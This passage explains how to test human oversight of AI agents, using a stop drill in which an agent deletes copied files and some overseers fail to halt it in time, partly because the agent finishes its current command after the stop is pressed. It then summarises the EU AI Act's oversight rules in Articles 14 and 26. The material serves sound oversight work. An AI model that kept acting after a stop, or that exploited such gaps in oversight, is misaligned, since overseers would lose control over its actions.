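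The company then runs one stop drill with each overseer. At an unannounced time, an agent working on copied files starts to delete a folder, and the loss becomes permanent 60 seconds after the first sign of the deletion appears in the trace. Eight of the ten overseers had predicted that they would stop it in time, but only four do. Of the other six, three press the button within the 60 seconds but the agent finishes its current command before stopping, and three notice too late.

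These failures need different remedies. The company can help the first three people by making the stop button cut off the agent's access to the files immediately. The other three need an earlier warning or more time to restore the folder, and a faster button wouldn't help them. More training in how to press the button wouldn't help any of the six.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Providers have to build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

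- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

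These rules were originally due to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Many agents fall outside both groups. For instance, an agent that edits a company's website wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

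Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how well an overseer performs. A provider has to make effective oversight possible, and an employer has to appoint a competent person, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require planted tests or timed stop drills. A company could use such tests as evidence that its oversight is effective. It could also meet the specific requirements on paper with a working stop button, a training course and a named overseer, without finding out how many harmful actions that person would stop.
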